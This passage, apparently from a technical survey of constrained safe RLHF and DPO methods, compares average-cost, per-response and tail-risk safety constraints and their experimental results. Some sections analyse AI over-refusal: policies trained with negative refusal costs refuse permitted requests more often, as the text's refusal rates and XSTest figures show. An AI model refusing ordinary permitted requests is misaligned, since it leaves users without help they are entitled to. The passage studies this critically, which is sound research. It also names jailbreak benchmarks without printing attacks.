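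*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a simple example of a policy that meets a safety limit on average but exceeds it in many episodes. An agent can go left as often as it likes, gaining 1 reward and taking 1 damage each time, before it goes right and stops. If average damage may be at most 5, an optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every step, and its damage exceeds 5 in about a third of episodes. If damage may never exceed 5, the best policy goes left exactly five times and earns the same average reward, so a stricter limit does not always reduce reward.

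*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of writing a safety constraint. Several differ only in whether they limit the cost of each step or the total cost, so they are equivalent when a response has a single cost at its last token. All the costs in the survey lie between 0 and 1, and the proofs require them to be non-negative. A safe response therefore cannot lower the total, whereas in Safe RLHF it can have a negative cost that offsets an unsafe response given to someone else.

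The survey also describes limits on the probability of reaching any unsafe state during an episode as quite hard to optimise directly. Single responses avoid this difficulty because, with the label itself as the cost, the average cost is the violation rate, which Safe RLHF's algorithm can limit without modification. Conversations do not avoid it. If each of ten responses has an independent 5% chance of being unsafe, the chance that at least one is unsafe is about 40%. A common workaround is to limit the expected number of unsafe responses, 0.5 in this example, because it is never smaller than that probability.

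The violation rate depends only on which side of the cost model's safety boundary each response falls on, which people can check with safety labels. CVaR depends on how large the highest costs are, which binary labels don't measure. A limit on CVaR is therefore most useful when other information, such as severity ratings, determines how much worse one unsafe response is than another.

Methods for limiting tails and probabilities are older than language models, and *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) gave algorithms for both. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related approach for language models that maximises the average reward of the worst responses, without a separate cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) keeps the limit on average cost but adds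 a guarantee about the probability of meeting it.

### Two ways to reach 5%

Suppose the developer of the locked-car model wants C to appear at most 5% of the time. With $\beta = 1$ as before, the developer can keep the existing costs and raise the multiplier to about 1.19, or assign a cost of 1 to C and 0 to A and B, which requires a multiplier of about 3.82.

| Policy | A: refuses | B: lawful help | C: fit for theft | Average reward | Average cost | Average cost of the worst tenth |
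|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original costs, $\lambda = 0.447$ | 0.110 | 0.520 | 0.370 | 2.15 | 0.00 | 2.0 |
| Original costs, $\lambda = 1.19$ | 0.292 | 0.657 | 0.050 | 1.47 | −1.14 | 0.5 |
| Flat cost, $\lambda = 3.82$ | 0.113 | 0.837 | 0.050 | 1.82 | −0.96 | 0.5 |

The last two columns use the original costs for all three policies. The two new policies give C equally often, but the one trained on the original costs refuses 29% of the time, and the one trained on the flat cost refuses 11% of the time.

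Under the original costs, the policy benefits from being safer than it needs to be. The cost of a refusal (A) is 1 lower than the cost of lawful help (B), so each unit of $\lambda$ multiplies the odds of a refusal against lawful help by $e$, or about 2.7. At $\lambda = 1.19$ there are 0.44 refusals for every lawful answer, up from 0.14 with no safety term. The flat cost is the same for both, so the ratio stays at 0.14 however high $\lambda$ is.

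None of these policies would meet a limit of zero on the worst tenth. The worst tenth of the 5% policies is half C, with a cost of 2, and half B, with a cost of −1, for an average of 0.5. C would have to fall to 3.3% to bring this average down to zero.

With a flat cost, however, the policy can't learn that one unsafe response is less harmful than another. Small errors in the cost model also matter more, since a response with a learned cost of 0.1 gets the full penalty and one with −0.1 gets none. A compromise is to keep the graded cost for unsafe responses and set it to zero for safe ones.

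### Penalising only the positive part

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) take this approach in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They call the problem with averages *safety compensation* and illustrate it with two prompts. A model's response to one has a cost of −10, and its response to the other has a cost of +5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though half its responses are unsafe. Because the average already meets the limit, training can focus on making both responses more helpful without making the second one safe.

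Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces the cost with its positive part, $\{C\}^+ = \max(C, 0)$. The two responses then have costs of 0 and 5, with an average of 2.5. An average of numbers that are never negative can be zero only if all of them are zero, so the requirement that every response be safe becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\{C(x,y)\}^+\big] = 0.$$

This is an expected value, which policy-gradient methods can work with. The objective is

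$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\{C(x,y)\}^+\big].$$

Peng and colleagues use the same argument as for the Lagrangian to prove that this problem is equivalent to maximising the penalised reward while keeping every response safe.

Each training step goes as follows:

1. The policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch, and the reward and cost models score it.
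2. The algorithm divides the batch into safe responses, with a cost of zero or less, and unsafe ones.
3. For safe responses, it updates the policy using the reward advantage alone.
4. For unsafe responses, it uses $(\hat A_R - \lambda \hat A_C)/(1+\lambda)$, as Safe RLHF does for all responses.
5. It raises $\lambda$ in proportion to the batch average of $\{C\}^+$, up to a maximum.

The batch has to be divided because an advantage measures a response relative to the critic's estimate. A response can have a lower cost than estimated and still be unsafe, so the sign of its advantage doesn't show whether it is safe.

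In the locked-car example, the first Safe RLHF update from the reference model with $\lambda = 1$ neither raised nor lowered the refusal (A). It raised B and lowered C, each with a strength of 0.5. RePO treats C the same way but updates A and B using their reward advantages, −1.67 and 0.33. The refusal becomes less likely from the first step because its very low cost no longer counts in its favor.

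### Why the penalty never falls

The weight $\lambda$ in RePO can never fall, because the average of $\{C\}^+$, the positive part of $C$, is never negative. In Safe RLHF, the multiplier falls when the policy is strictly within the limit. Slater's condition requires such a policy, and none can exist in RePO, so the usual guarantee that a finite multiplier solves the problem does not apply. Peng and colleagues therefore describe $\lambda$ as a penalty and not a Lagrange multiplier.

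The locked-car example has no finite solution. The probability of C is

$$\frac{e^{3-2\lambda}}{1 + e^2 + e^{3-2\lambda}},$$

which is 5% at $\lambda = 1.91$ and about 0.01% at $\lambda = 5$, but never zero. As $\lambda$ grows, the policy approaches 12% refusals and 88% lawful help. The same holds for real language models, which give every possible response some probability when they sample from all tokens. Strictly speaking, no such model can meet the per-response constraint, and Peng and colleagues aim for safety on nearly all responses.

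In practice, RePO caps $\lambda$, at 15 for Alpaca-7B. At the cap, it penalizes the positive part of the cost with a fixed weight, so a response slightly over the boundary may still be worth giving if its reward is high enough. A small average positive part is also ambiguous, because an average of 0.1 could mean that 5% of responses have a cost of 2 or that half have a cost of 0.2.

### How RePO performed

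To test for safety compensation, Peng and colleagues chose prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was already below zero but nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with a limit on the average cost did not improve safety further. About a third of the responses in each batch of 128 were still unsafe at the end of training, compared with only a few for RePO. This is good evidence that safety compensation happens in real training, because the same cost model was used to limit the average and to count the unsafe responses.

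In the main experiments, they fine-tuned Alpaca-7B and a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, with the first-round reward and cost models of Dai and colleagues.

| Starting model | Method | Average learned cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4o | Change in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% | −0.71 |
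| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% | +1.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% | −1.20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% | +0.16 |

The Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B has an average cost of −12.50, far below the limit of zero, but the cost model still classifies more than 9% of its responses as unsafe. With RePO, that figure falls to under 4%.

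RePO is well ahead in both safety columns, but the columns can't be compared because they use different prompts. The cost model scored responses to the test prompts of PKU-SafeRLHF, which come from the same source as the training prompts. GPT-4o scored responses to 418 prompts from four other test sets, covering physical danger, hateful speech, controversial topics and malicious instructions, plus 100 from PKU-SafeRLHF. It scored each response out of 10, and those above 5 counted as safe. The drop from 96% to 72% could come from harder prompts, a stricter judge or overoptimisation of the cost model, which had also guided the training.

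Peng and colleagues regard the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of the positive part alone, but the methods differed in other ways. For Alpaca-7B, they used the Safe RLHF model released by Dai and colleagues, who trained it with a KL coefficient of 0.1, while RePO used 0.05. For Llama-3.2-3B, Peng and colleagues trained both models, but RePO's policy learning rate was 2.5 times as high. RePO also scaled the reward signal down to a tenth or less of its size. Some of the gain may come from these settings.

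They didn't count refusals either, so they didn't test the prediction from the locked-car example that dropping the negative costs leads to fewer refusals. The nearest evidence is the reward, which rose slightly with RePO and fell with Safe RLHF on both models, as one would expect if RePO led to fewer refusals.

### Comparing whole distributions of cost

RePO compares each response with a fixed boundary. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which instead compares the policy's costs with the reference model's, from the safest responses to the most harmful.

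The comparison uses quantiles. The quantile $Q_\pi(q)$ is the cost that a share $q$ of the policy's responses don't exceed. If $Q_\pi(0.9) = 1$, for instance, 90% of responses cost 1 or less. A policy is safer than the reference model in the sense of *first-order stochastic dominance* if

$$Q_\pi(q) \le Q_{\text{ref}}(q) \quad \text{for every } q \text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

Equivalently, the policy exceeds any given level of cost no more often than the reference model does. This condition is demanding, but it is relative to the reference model. If the reference model gives C a third of the time, a policy that gives it 32% of the time and is otherwise the same satisfies the condition.

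RAD adds up the gaps at the quantiles where the policy is better than the reference model, and requires the total to reach a minimum $\kappa$:

$$G(\pi) = \int_0^1 \max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\pi(q),\, 0\big)\, dq \;\ge\; \kappa.$$

This doesn't enforce dominance, because the sum leaves out every quantile where the policy is worse. In the locked-car example, the reference model's costs are −2, −1 and 2, each a third of the time. Another policy might refuse half the time and give C the other half.

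| Share of responses, from lowest cost | Reference cost | Policy cost | Counted as improvement | Ignored as deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | −1 | −2 | 1 × 1/6 = 0.17 | 0 |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 3 × 1/6 = 0.50 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

With $\kappa = 0.15$, this policy meets the constraint, but it gives C 50% of the time instead of 33%, and its average cost rises from −0.33 to 0. Safety compensation therefore occurs again, this time between quantiles. Enforcing dominance would require the ignored column to add up to zero.

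Chittepu and colleagues prove that the improvement in average cost equals the counted gaps minus the ignored ones. They note that meeting the constraint therefore guarantees an improvement of $\kappa$ only if the ignored gaps vanish, and they report that these gaps typically approach zero towards the end of training. This is plausible, since training that lowers costs tends to lower most of them, but it should be checked by measuring the ignored gaps after each run.

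### Giving the tail more weight

RAD can also give some quantiles more weight than others. With weights $w(q)$ that add up to 1 and never decrease as $q$ rises, the weighted average of the quantiles,

$$\rho_w(\pi) = \int_0^1 w(q)\, Q_\pi(q)\, dq,$$

is called a *spectral risk measure*. Equal weights give the average cost. Putting all the weight on the top tenth gives CVaR for the worst tenth of responses. Other choices raise the weight gradually towards the most harmful responses. The relation between gaps and improvement carries over, so the weighted constraint guarantees a reduction in $\rho_w$ under the same condition about the ignored gaps. Weighting the top tenth would also rule out the policy in the table, because its worst tenth is no better than the reference model's.

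To train with this constraint, RAD estimates the quantiles from a batch of sampled responses. It then treats the sum of gaps as an optimal transport problem, the problem of moving one distribution onto another with the lowest total transport cost. A small entropy term makes the solution change smoothly with the response costs, so it has a usable gradient. In the policy update, a response gets credit for each quantile that its cost doesn't exceed, so the lowest-cost responses get the most credit. A multiplier controls the strength of the constraint.

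Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on the BeaverTails data, with seven weightings and three runs of each. They set $\kappa$ to 10 and gave Safe RLHF a threshold of −10, which required about the same improvement because the reference model's average cost was close to zero. They tested the models on HarmBench, a set of prompts that were not used in training and are designed to provoke harmful responses. GPT-4o-mini judged which of two responses was less harmful.

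| RAD weighting | Safe on BeaverTails, by the cost model | HarmBench wins over Safe RLHF | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| Around a single high quantile | 88% | 39.6% | 28.6% | 31.8% |
| Worst tenth (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
| Linear | 94% | 34.2% | 37.0% | 28.9% |
| Wang | 96% | 24.7% | 49.7% | 25.5% |
| Exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |
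| Power | 96% | 30.4% | 48.9% | 20.7% |

Safe RLHF scored 93% on BeaverTails. On HarmBench, five of the seven weightings won more comparisons against it than they lost. The lead is clearest for the power weighting, while for CVaR it is smaller than the variation between runs. The gains seem to come from weighting the tail rather than from comparing whole distributions, since the version with equal weights was not ahead on either test. However, the Wang weighting also weights the tail and was only level with Safe RLHF.

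The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost in its worst tenth of responses, and the cost model classified more of its responses as safe. Average cost and tail cost therefore ranked these two trained models in opposite orders. The CVaR version also won fewer helpfulness comparisons under the reward model, while the equal, Wang, exponential and power versions were about level with Safe RLHF.

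The two methods also used different training algorithms. RAD had no critic and compared two responses to each prompt, while Safe RLHF used PPO. Training both with the same algorithm would be a fairer test of the constraint.

### A fixed penalty on the average excess

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, also use a positive part, but apply it after taking the average. Their method maximises

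$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \lambda \max\big(\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] - d,\; 0\big)$$

with a fixed $\lambda$, plus the usual KL penalty. The order of the two operations makes a large difference.

| Quantity | Costs of −10 and +5 | Locked-car policy with C at 37% |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | −2.5 | 0 |
| Positive part of the average (Certifiable Safe RLHF) | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the positive parts (RePO) | 2.5 | 0.74 |
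| Violation rate | 50% | 37% |

With a threshold of zero, Certifiable Safe RLHF applies no penalty in either example. According to the paper, the method enforces safety in expectation rather than for each sample because a limit on every response would make the optimisation brittle. Safety compensation is therefore still possible.

The method does improve on an ordinary fixed penalty, because the developer doesn't have to find the exact weight. With the penalty $\lambda C$, the developer of the locked-car model has to set the weight at 0.447, since a higher one makes the policy stricter than necessary. When the penalty applies only to the excess over the limit, any weight above 0.447 has the same best policy, because going below the limit doesn't reduce the penalty further.

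In practice, the algorithm estimates the average from a small batch and applies the cost gradient at full strength whenever the estimate is over the limit, and not at all otherwise. A policy near the limit will often trigger the penalty by chance, and a larger weight then pushes the policy further. This may be why many responses fell to low rewards when Pandit and colleagues tested a weight of 30.

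### What "certifiable" covers

The guarantee is a theorem about the best policy for this objective. If rewards are at most $R_{\max}$ in size and $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, that policy gets at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit, and its average cost exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$. The proof relies on the unstated assumption that rewards aren't negative. If they can be as low as $-R_{\max}$, the same argument requires $\lambda \ge 2R_{\max}/\varepsilon$.

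The bound is also loose. In the locked-car example, where rewards go up to 3, the bound requires a weight of 30 to guarantee an excess of at most 0.1. Without the KL penalty, any weight above 1/3 would prevent any excess. Pandit and colleagues don't use $R_{\max}$ in their algorithm and chose $\lambda = 20$ by experiment.

So the certificate covers only the average learned cost of an ideal policy on the training prompts. The policy that gives instructions that could be used for theft 37% of the time would be certified as safe. The certificate doesn't cover individual responses, mistakes in the cost model, new prompts or a network whose training stops before reaching the optimum.

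The cost model outputs a probability between 0 and 1, but the listed settings give the threshold as −0.4 or −0.5. If these values are meant literally, no policy could meet the limit, and the penalty would always be active, like an ordinary fixed penalty. This may only be a matter of sign, since other parts of the paper treat 0.5 as the boundary for a single response. But 0.5 would be a poor limit on the average, because if the probabilities are accurate, their average is the violation rate, and half of all responses could be unsafe.

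### A cost model without comparisons

The cost model in Certifiable Safe RLHF is a plain classifier. Pandit and colleagues started from Llama-2-7B-chat and trained its last six layers on 2,500 prompt–response pairs that people had marked safe or unsafe. Any response that could help someone do harm counted as unsafe, whatever the user's apparent intent. The pairs included harmless responses with alarming words in them, because the researchers had found that the Safe RLHF cost model was sensitive to such words. In one example, a character in a novel needs to pick a lock, and the response says this isn't realistic without a tool and suggests a locksmith. The Safe RLHF model scored the response as unsafe, but the new classifier scored it as safe.

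Pandit and colleagues also argue that comparisons can push a safe response over the boundary. $K$ responses give $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons but only $K$ labels, so the comparisons would outweigh the labels as $K$ grows. In their worked example, one response has a cost of −0.9 and another safe response is slightly more harmful. With about five responses, the second one's cost rises above zero.

This objection does not apply to the loss that Dai and colleagues used, which repeats both responses' labels for every pair, so the number of label terms grows as fast as the number of comparisons. When there are equal numbers of label terms and comparisons, the second response's best cost satisfies $\sigma(C_2) = \sigma(-0.9 - C_2)$, which gives $C_2 = -0.45$. This cost stays on the safe side however many responses there are.

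The measured difference between the cost models is harder to explain. On 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF test data, Pandit and colleagues found that the Safe RLHF cost model marked 422 of 466 safe responses as unsafe, while a classifier trained on the same data marked only 22. That would put the Safe RLHF model's accuracy at 58%, but Dai and colleagues measured between 85% and 96%. Peng and colleagues found that the released first-round model marked 44% of Alpaca-7B's responses as safe, close to the 47% that people had judged safe in the original study. Pandit and colleagues may have used a different boundary between safe and unsafe, or a different input format.

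The clearest evidence for the method comes from an experiment that swapped the cost model and the objective separately. People judged responses to 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a set of attempts to get around a model's safety training.

| Cost model | Objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Learned multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty on the excess | 67.5% | 62.5% |
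| New classifier | Learned multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| New classifier | Fixed penalty on the excess | 91.5% | 85.5% |

A separate safety classifier, WildGuard, showed a similar pattern, from 53.0% safe in the first row to 93.5% in the last. Each change helped, and the two together helped more than the sum of their separate effects. The classifier's training data included prompts modelled on JailbreakBench, which probably explains part of its advantage. The new objective also weights cost 20 times as heavily as reward when the penalty is active, so the gain could come from the penalty's strength rather than its form.

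Pandit and colleagues give a second guarantee that applies to single responses. The model writes $N$ candidates for a prompt, and a selection step picks the one with the highest $R - \lambda \max(C - d, 0)$. If rewards aren't negative, $\lambda$ is large enough, and at least one candidate is within the limit $d$, the selected response exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$. On 80 prompts with ten candidates each, an expert judged 76 of the selected responses safe, compared with 49 when the candidates and scores came from Safe RLHF.

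This kind of selection can compensate for a policy that is safe only on average. The locked-car policy that gives C 37% of the time would produce ten unsafe candidates in a row about once in 21,000 attempts. One could also drop the penalty and discard every candidate over the limit, so that the selected response would be within the limit whenever any candidate was. That guarantee would still apply only to the learned cost, and generating each answer would take ten times as much computation.

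## Enforcing the constraint without reinforcement learning

Most of Safe RLHF's training time goes to generating and scoring new responses. In *SafeDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) timed Safe RLHF on a 7-billion-parameter model. Training the policy took a little over nine hours, and training the reward and cost models took another 37 minutes. Their own method took 23 minutes, because it learns from a fixed set of labelled pairs and generates no text during training.

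The methods in this section build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023 to replace both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. DPO has no obvious place for a constraint, and the methods differ mainly in how they add one.

### From comparisons straight to a policy

The best KL-penalised policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$. DPO solves this formula for the reward:

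$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, but the Bradley–Terry model only needs the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both. It cancels, which leaves an implied reward gap:

$$g_\pi(y_1,y_2) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}.$$

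Putting this gap into the loss for a reward model gives the DPO loss, with $y_w$ the response people chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(g_\pi(y_w,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Each update raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with a strength proportional to $\sigma(-g_\pi)$. The update is strong while the policy ranks the two responses in the wrong order and weakens once the order is correct.

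In the locked-car example, people prefer C to B for helpfulness 73% of the time. DPO's loss is smallest when the implied gap between them is 1, which makes C 2.7 times as likely as B if $\beta = 1$. RLHF's best policy has the same ratio (0.705 to 0.259), so DPO on helpfulness alone reaches the same unsafe policy with less computation.

We would like to replace $R$ with $R - \lambda C$, but annotators judged helpfulness and harm separately, so no dataset contains comparisons based on the combined objective.

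### Relabelling the comparisons

*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) creates the missing comparisons. Its method, Constrained DPO, still trains a reward model and a cost model, and uses them to score both responses in every existing pair. It then randomly picks a new winner for each pair, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula using $R - \lambda C$ as the score.

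With $\lambda = 0.447$, the combined score is 2.45 for B and 2.11 for C. B wins 58% of the relabelled comparisons with C, up from 27% of the original ones. DPO on the new labels makes B 1.4 times as likely as C, the same ratio as in the best policy under an average-cost limit of zero.

To find $\lambda$, the method samples responses from the trained policy, estimates their average cost and adjusts $\lambda$ in the usual way. Each new value of $\lambda$ requires new labels and another DPO run.

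Liu and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B with 2,000 prompts from BeaverTails and five responses to each. The learned reward and cost models scored the responses.

| Model | Average reward | Average cost | Spread of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.78 | 10.63 | 19.72 |
| DPO on helpfulness | 6.16 | 12.45 | 18.63 |
| Beaver-v1 (Safe RLHF) | 0.39 | −11.64 | 10.14 |
| Constrained DPO, $\lambda = 1$ | 2.90 | −9.47 | 12.41 |
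| Constrained DPO, $\lambda = 0.4$ | 4.26 | −0.58 | 16.70 |

Liu and colleagues regard $\lambda = 0.4$ as the best setting, since it meets the cost limit of zero with the highest reward. But if the last column gives standard deviations and the costs are roughly bell-shaped, about 49% of that model's responses have a cost above zero. This is safety compensation again, and changing the training algorithm doesn't prevent it. The comparison with Beaver-v1 is also uneven, because Beaver-v1 started from a different base model and ended far below the limit, so it lost more reward than the constraint required.

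### Finding the multiplier before training

One-shot dualization, the method of Huang and colleagues, avoids the repeated DPO runs by computing $\lambda$ in advance from the dual function $D(\lambda)$. The slope of $D$ is the threshold minus the average cost:

$$D'(\lambda) = d - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[C].$$

A higher $\lambda$ never raises the average cost, so the slope of $D$ never falls as $\lambda$ increases. $D$ is therefore convex, and a simple search finds its lowest point. If $\lambda$ is above zero at that point, the slope is zero and the average cost equals the threshold.

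The slope depends on the average cost of $\pi_\lambda$, a policy that nobody has trained yet. One can still estimate it from the reference model's responses by giving each sampled response $y_i$ the weight

$$w_i = \exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y_i) - \lambda\, C(x,y_i)}{\beta}\right)$$

and taking the weighted average of their costs. Suppose the reference model in the locked-car example produces A, B and C once each. At $\lambda = 0$ the weights are 1, 7.4 and 20.1, and the weighted average cost is 1.08, which is the cost of the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce.

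The estimate can only use responses that appear in the sample. If the reference model gives some excellent safe answer one time in a thousand, 128 samples miss it 88% of the time. The method works best when the policy doesn't have to move far from the reference model.

After finding $\lambda$, Huang and colleagues relabel the comparisons and fine-tune the model once. One version, MoCAN, takes its scores from reward and cost models. The other, PeCAN, uses the rewards implied by two language models, one trained for helpfulness and one for safety.

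The one-shot calculation assumes that fine-tuning will reach the policy it was computed for. *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (Zhang et al., 2025) drops this assumption by alternating between training the policy and updating $\lambda$, so each update uses the policy that training has produced. Its theory is mainly about the duality gap that arises because a network can't represent every policy. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) describes the method as a multi-shot version of one-shot dualization.

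### Training for helpfulness first, then safety

Wachi, Tran and colleagues found a way to use the separate comparisons as they are, in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024), or SACPO. Let $\pi_R$ be the best policy for helpfulness alone. The best policy for $R - \lambda C$ is then

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}\, e^{-\lambda C(x,y)/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi_R(y \mid x)\, e^{-\lambda C(x,y)/\beta}.$$

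The right-hand side is the solution to a KL-penalised problem with $\pi_R$ as the reference model, $-C$ as the reward and $\beta/\lambda$ as the KL coefficient. Two ordinary DPO runs are therefore enough. The first trains on the helpfulness comparisons and produces $\pi_R$. The second starts from $\pi_R$ and trains on the harm comparisons, with the safer response as the winner.

In the locked-car example, DPO on helpfulness gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.035, 0.259 and 0.705. Multiplying each by $e^{-0.447C}$ and rescaling so they sum to 1 gives 0.11, 0.52 and 0.37, exactly what a single run on the combined score would give.

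SACPO has no step for finding $\lambda$, so the developer has to choose it. They can't work it out from the harm comparisons, which don't show where the safety boundary is. A practical variant, P-SACPO, merges the weights of the helpful model and the safety-trained one, which lets a developer try different balances between helpfulness and safety without retraining.

Du and colleagues arrive at nearly the same method from another direction. They solve the formula for $\pi_\lambda$ for the cost instead of the reward, put the result into the Bradley–Terry model for harm comparisons, and replace the unknown reward with the implied reward of a helpfulness-trained model. With $y_s$ as the safer response and $y_h$ as the more harmful one, the loss for a pair simplifies to

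$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y_s \mid x)}{\pi_R(y_s \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_h \mid x)}{\pi_R(y_h \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

The original reference model cancels out, which leaves SACPO's DPO loss for safety. For a fixed $\lambda$, the two methods therefore train on the same objective. Du and colleagues add a rule for updating $\lambda$, which makes their method primal–dual.

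In theory, the method updates $\lambda$ by sampling responses from the current policy, asking several people to label each one, and using the log-odds of the share of "unsafe" labels as the response's estimated cost. This needs many labels per response. With only five, all five people would label a response with a true cost of −2 as safe 53% of the time, and its estimated cost would be minus infinity.

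The paper's theorem bounds both the lost reward and the excess cost, and the bounds shrink to zero with enough iterations, enough labels, and comparisons that cover the possible responses well. It assumes Slater's condition and applies to a policy drawn at random from all the iterations, not to the last one. The bounds also grow with the number of possible prompts times the number of possible responses, which for language is so large that the guarantee is not useful in practice. A second version of the algorithm removes the dependence on coverage by collecting new comparisons during training and favouring responses that the data cover poorly, but its bounds still contain the same product.

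In their experiments, Du and colleagues either fixed $\lambda$ at 1, 2, 3 or 4, or started from the model with $\lambda = 2$ and adjusted $\lambda$ using an existing cost model instead of people. The adjustment took less than an hour and improved the results considerably.

### Swapping pairs with safety labels

SafeDPO needs no multiplier because it targets the per-response constraint. Kim and colleagues define a reward that equals $R$ for safe responses and minus infinity for unsafe ones. The best policy for that reward gives unsafe responses zero probability and safe responses probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{R/\beta}$. In the locked-car example, this policy produces 12% refusals, 88% lawful help and no C, and RePO approaches it as its penalty weight grows.

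Under this reward, any safe response beats any unsafe one, so the safety labels are enough to correct the helpfulness comparisons:

- If the preferred response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, the two change places.
- If both responses are unsafe, the pair is dropped.

73% of people would find C more helpful than B. Because C is unsafe and B is safe, the method swaps the winner in those pairs before training. The remaining pairs already have B as the winner, so B now wins every comparison with C. Pairs of A and B don't change, so they still teach the model that lawful help is better than a refusal.

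Suppose there is another unsafe response, D, with even more detailed instructions for theft. A pair of C and D is excluded from training. This loses nothing in theory, because the ideal policy gives neither response. In practice, though, a prompt disappears from training if every response collected for it is unsafe, and the model can't learn that C is less harmful than D. Safe RLHF learns this from the harm comparisons.

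Kim and colleagues also add a margin $\Delta$ for pairs with one safe and one unsafe response:

$$-\log \sigma\big(g_\pi(y_w,y_l) - \Delta\big).$$

For these pairs, the push is now proportional to $\sigma(\Delta - g_\pi)$, so it stays strong until the implied gap reaches $\Delta$. The main experiments used $\Delta = 10$ and $\beta = 0.1$. With these values, the probability of the safe response relative to the unsafe one has to grow by a factor of $e^{100}$ before the push falls to half strength.

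### What the SafeDPO theorem covers

The theory assumes that rewards are bounded and that, for every prompt, the reference model gives safe responses a total probability of at least some $\delta > 0$. Kim and colleagues think the second assumption is mild, since a model can always refuse. They replace minus infinity with a finite penalty $M$ on unsafe responses and show that the best policy gives them a total probability of at most $\varepsilon$ whenever

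$$M \ge (r_{\max} - r_{\min}) + \beta \log \frac{1-\delta}{\delta} + \beta \log \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

In the locked-car example, a penalty of 5.25 is enough to hold C to 5%. The smallest penalty that would work is 3.82, so the bound is reasonably tight in this case. As $M$ grows, the best policy converges to the one that satisfies the per-response constraint.

The paper also proves that DPO on the swapped pairs has the same loss as DPO on comparisons generated by the ideal reward, and that $\Delta$ doesn't change the optimum. These results are weaker than they look, because for a pair of B and C the loss keeps falling as the implied gap grows, and approaches its minimum only as the gap goes to infinity. Training a real network always stops before then, at a point that depends on $\Delta$, the learning rate and the number of epochs. In the experiments, $\Delta = 50$ reduced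 helpfulness even though the theoretical optimum was unchanged.

The equivalence also assumes that the distribution of pairs covers everything the reference model might write. The actual training set has about 27,000 pairs, and the policy learns nothing directly about unsafe responses that are missing from it.

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B and compared the methods on prompts from the Safe RLHF test data. For SACPO and P-SACPO they used the published models. The helpfulness score is the output of a released Safe RLHF reward model, rescaled so that supervised fine-tuning gets 0 and DPO on helpfulness gets 10. The last column uses XSTest, which includes 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about killing someone in a video game. GPT-5.1 judged the refusals.

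| Method | Helpfulness | Safe, by the cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.0 | 45.5% | 53.0% | – |
| DPO on helpfulness | 10.0 | 37.6% | 43.4% | 0% |
| DPO on harmlessness | 0.5 | 75.7% | 83.8% | 4.0% |
| Safe RLHF | 4.2 | 89.0% | 96.6% | 3.2% |
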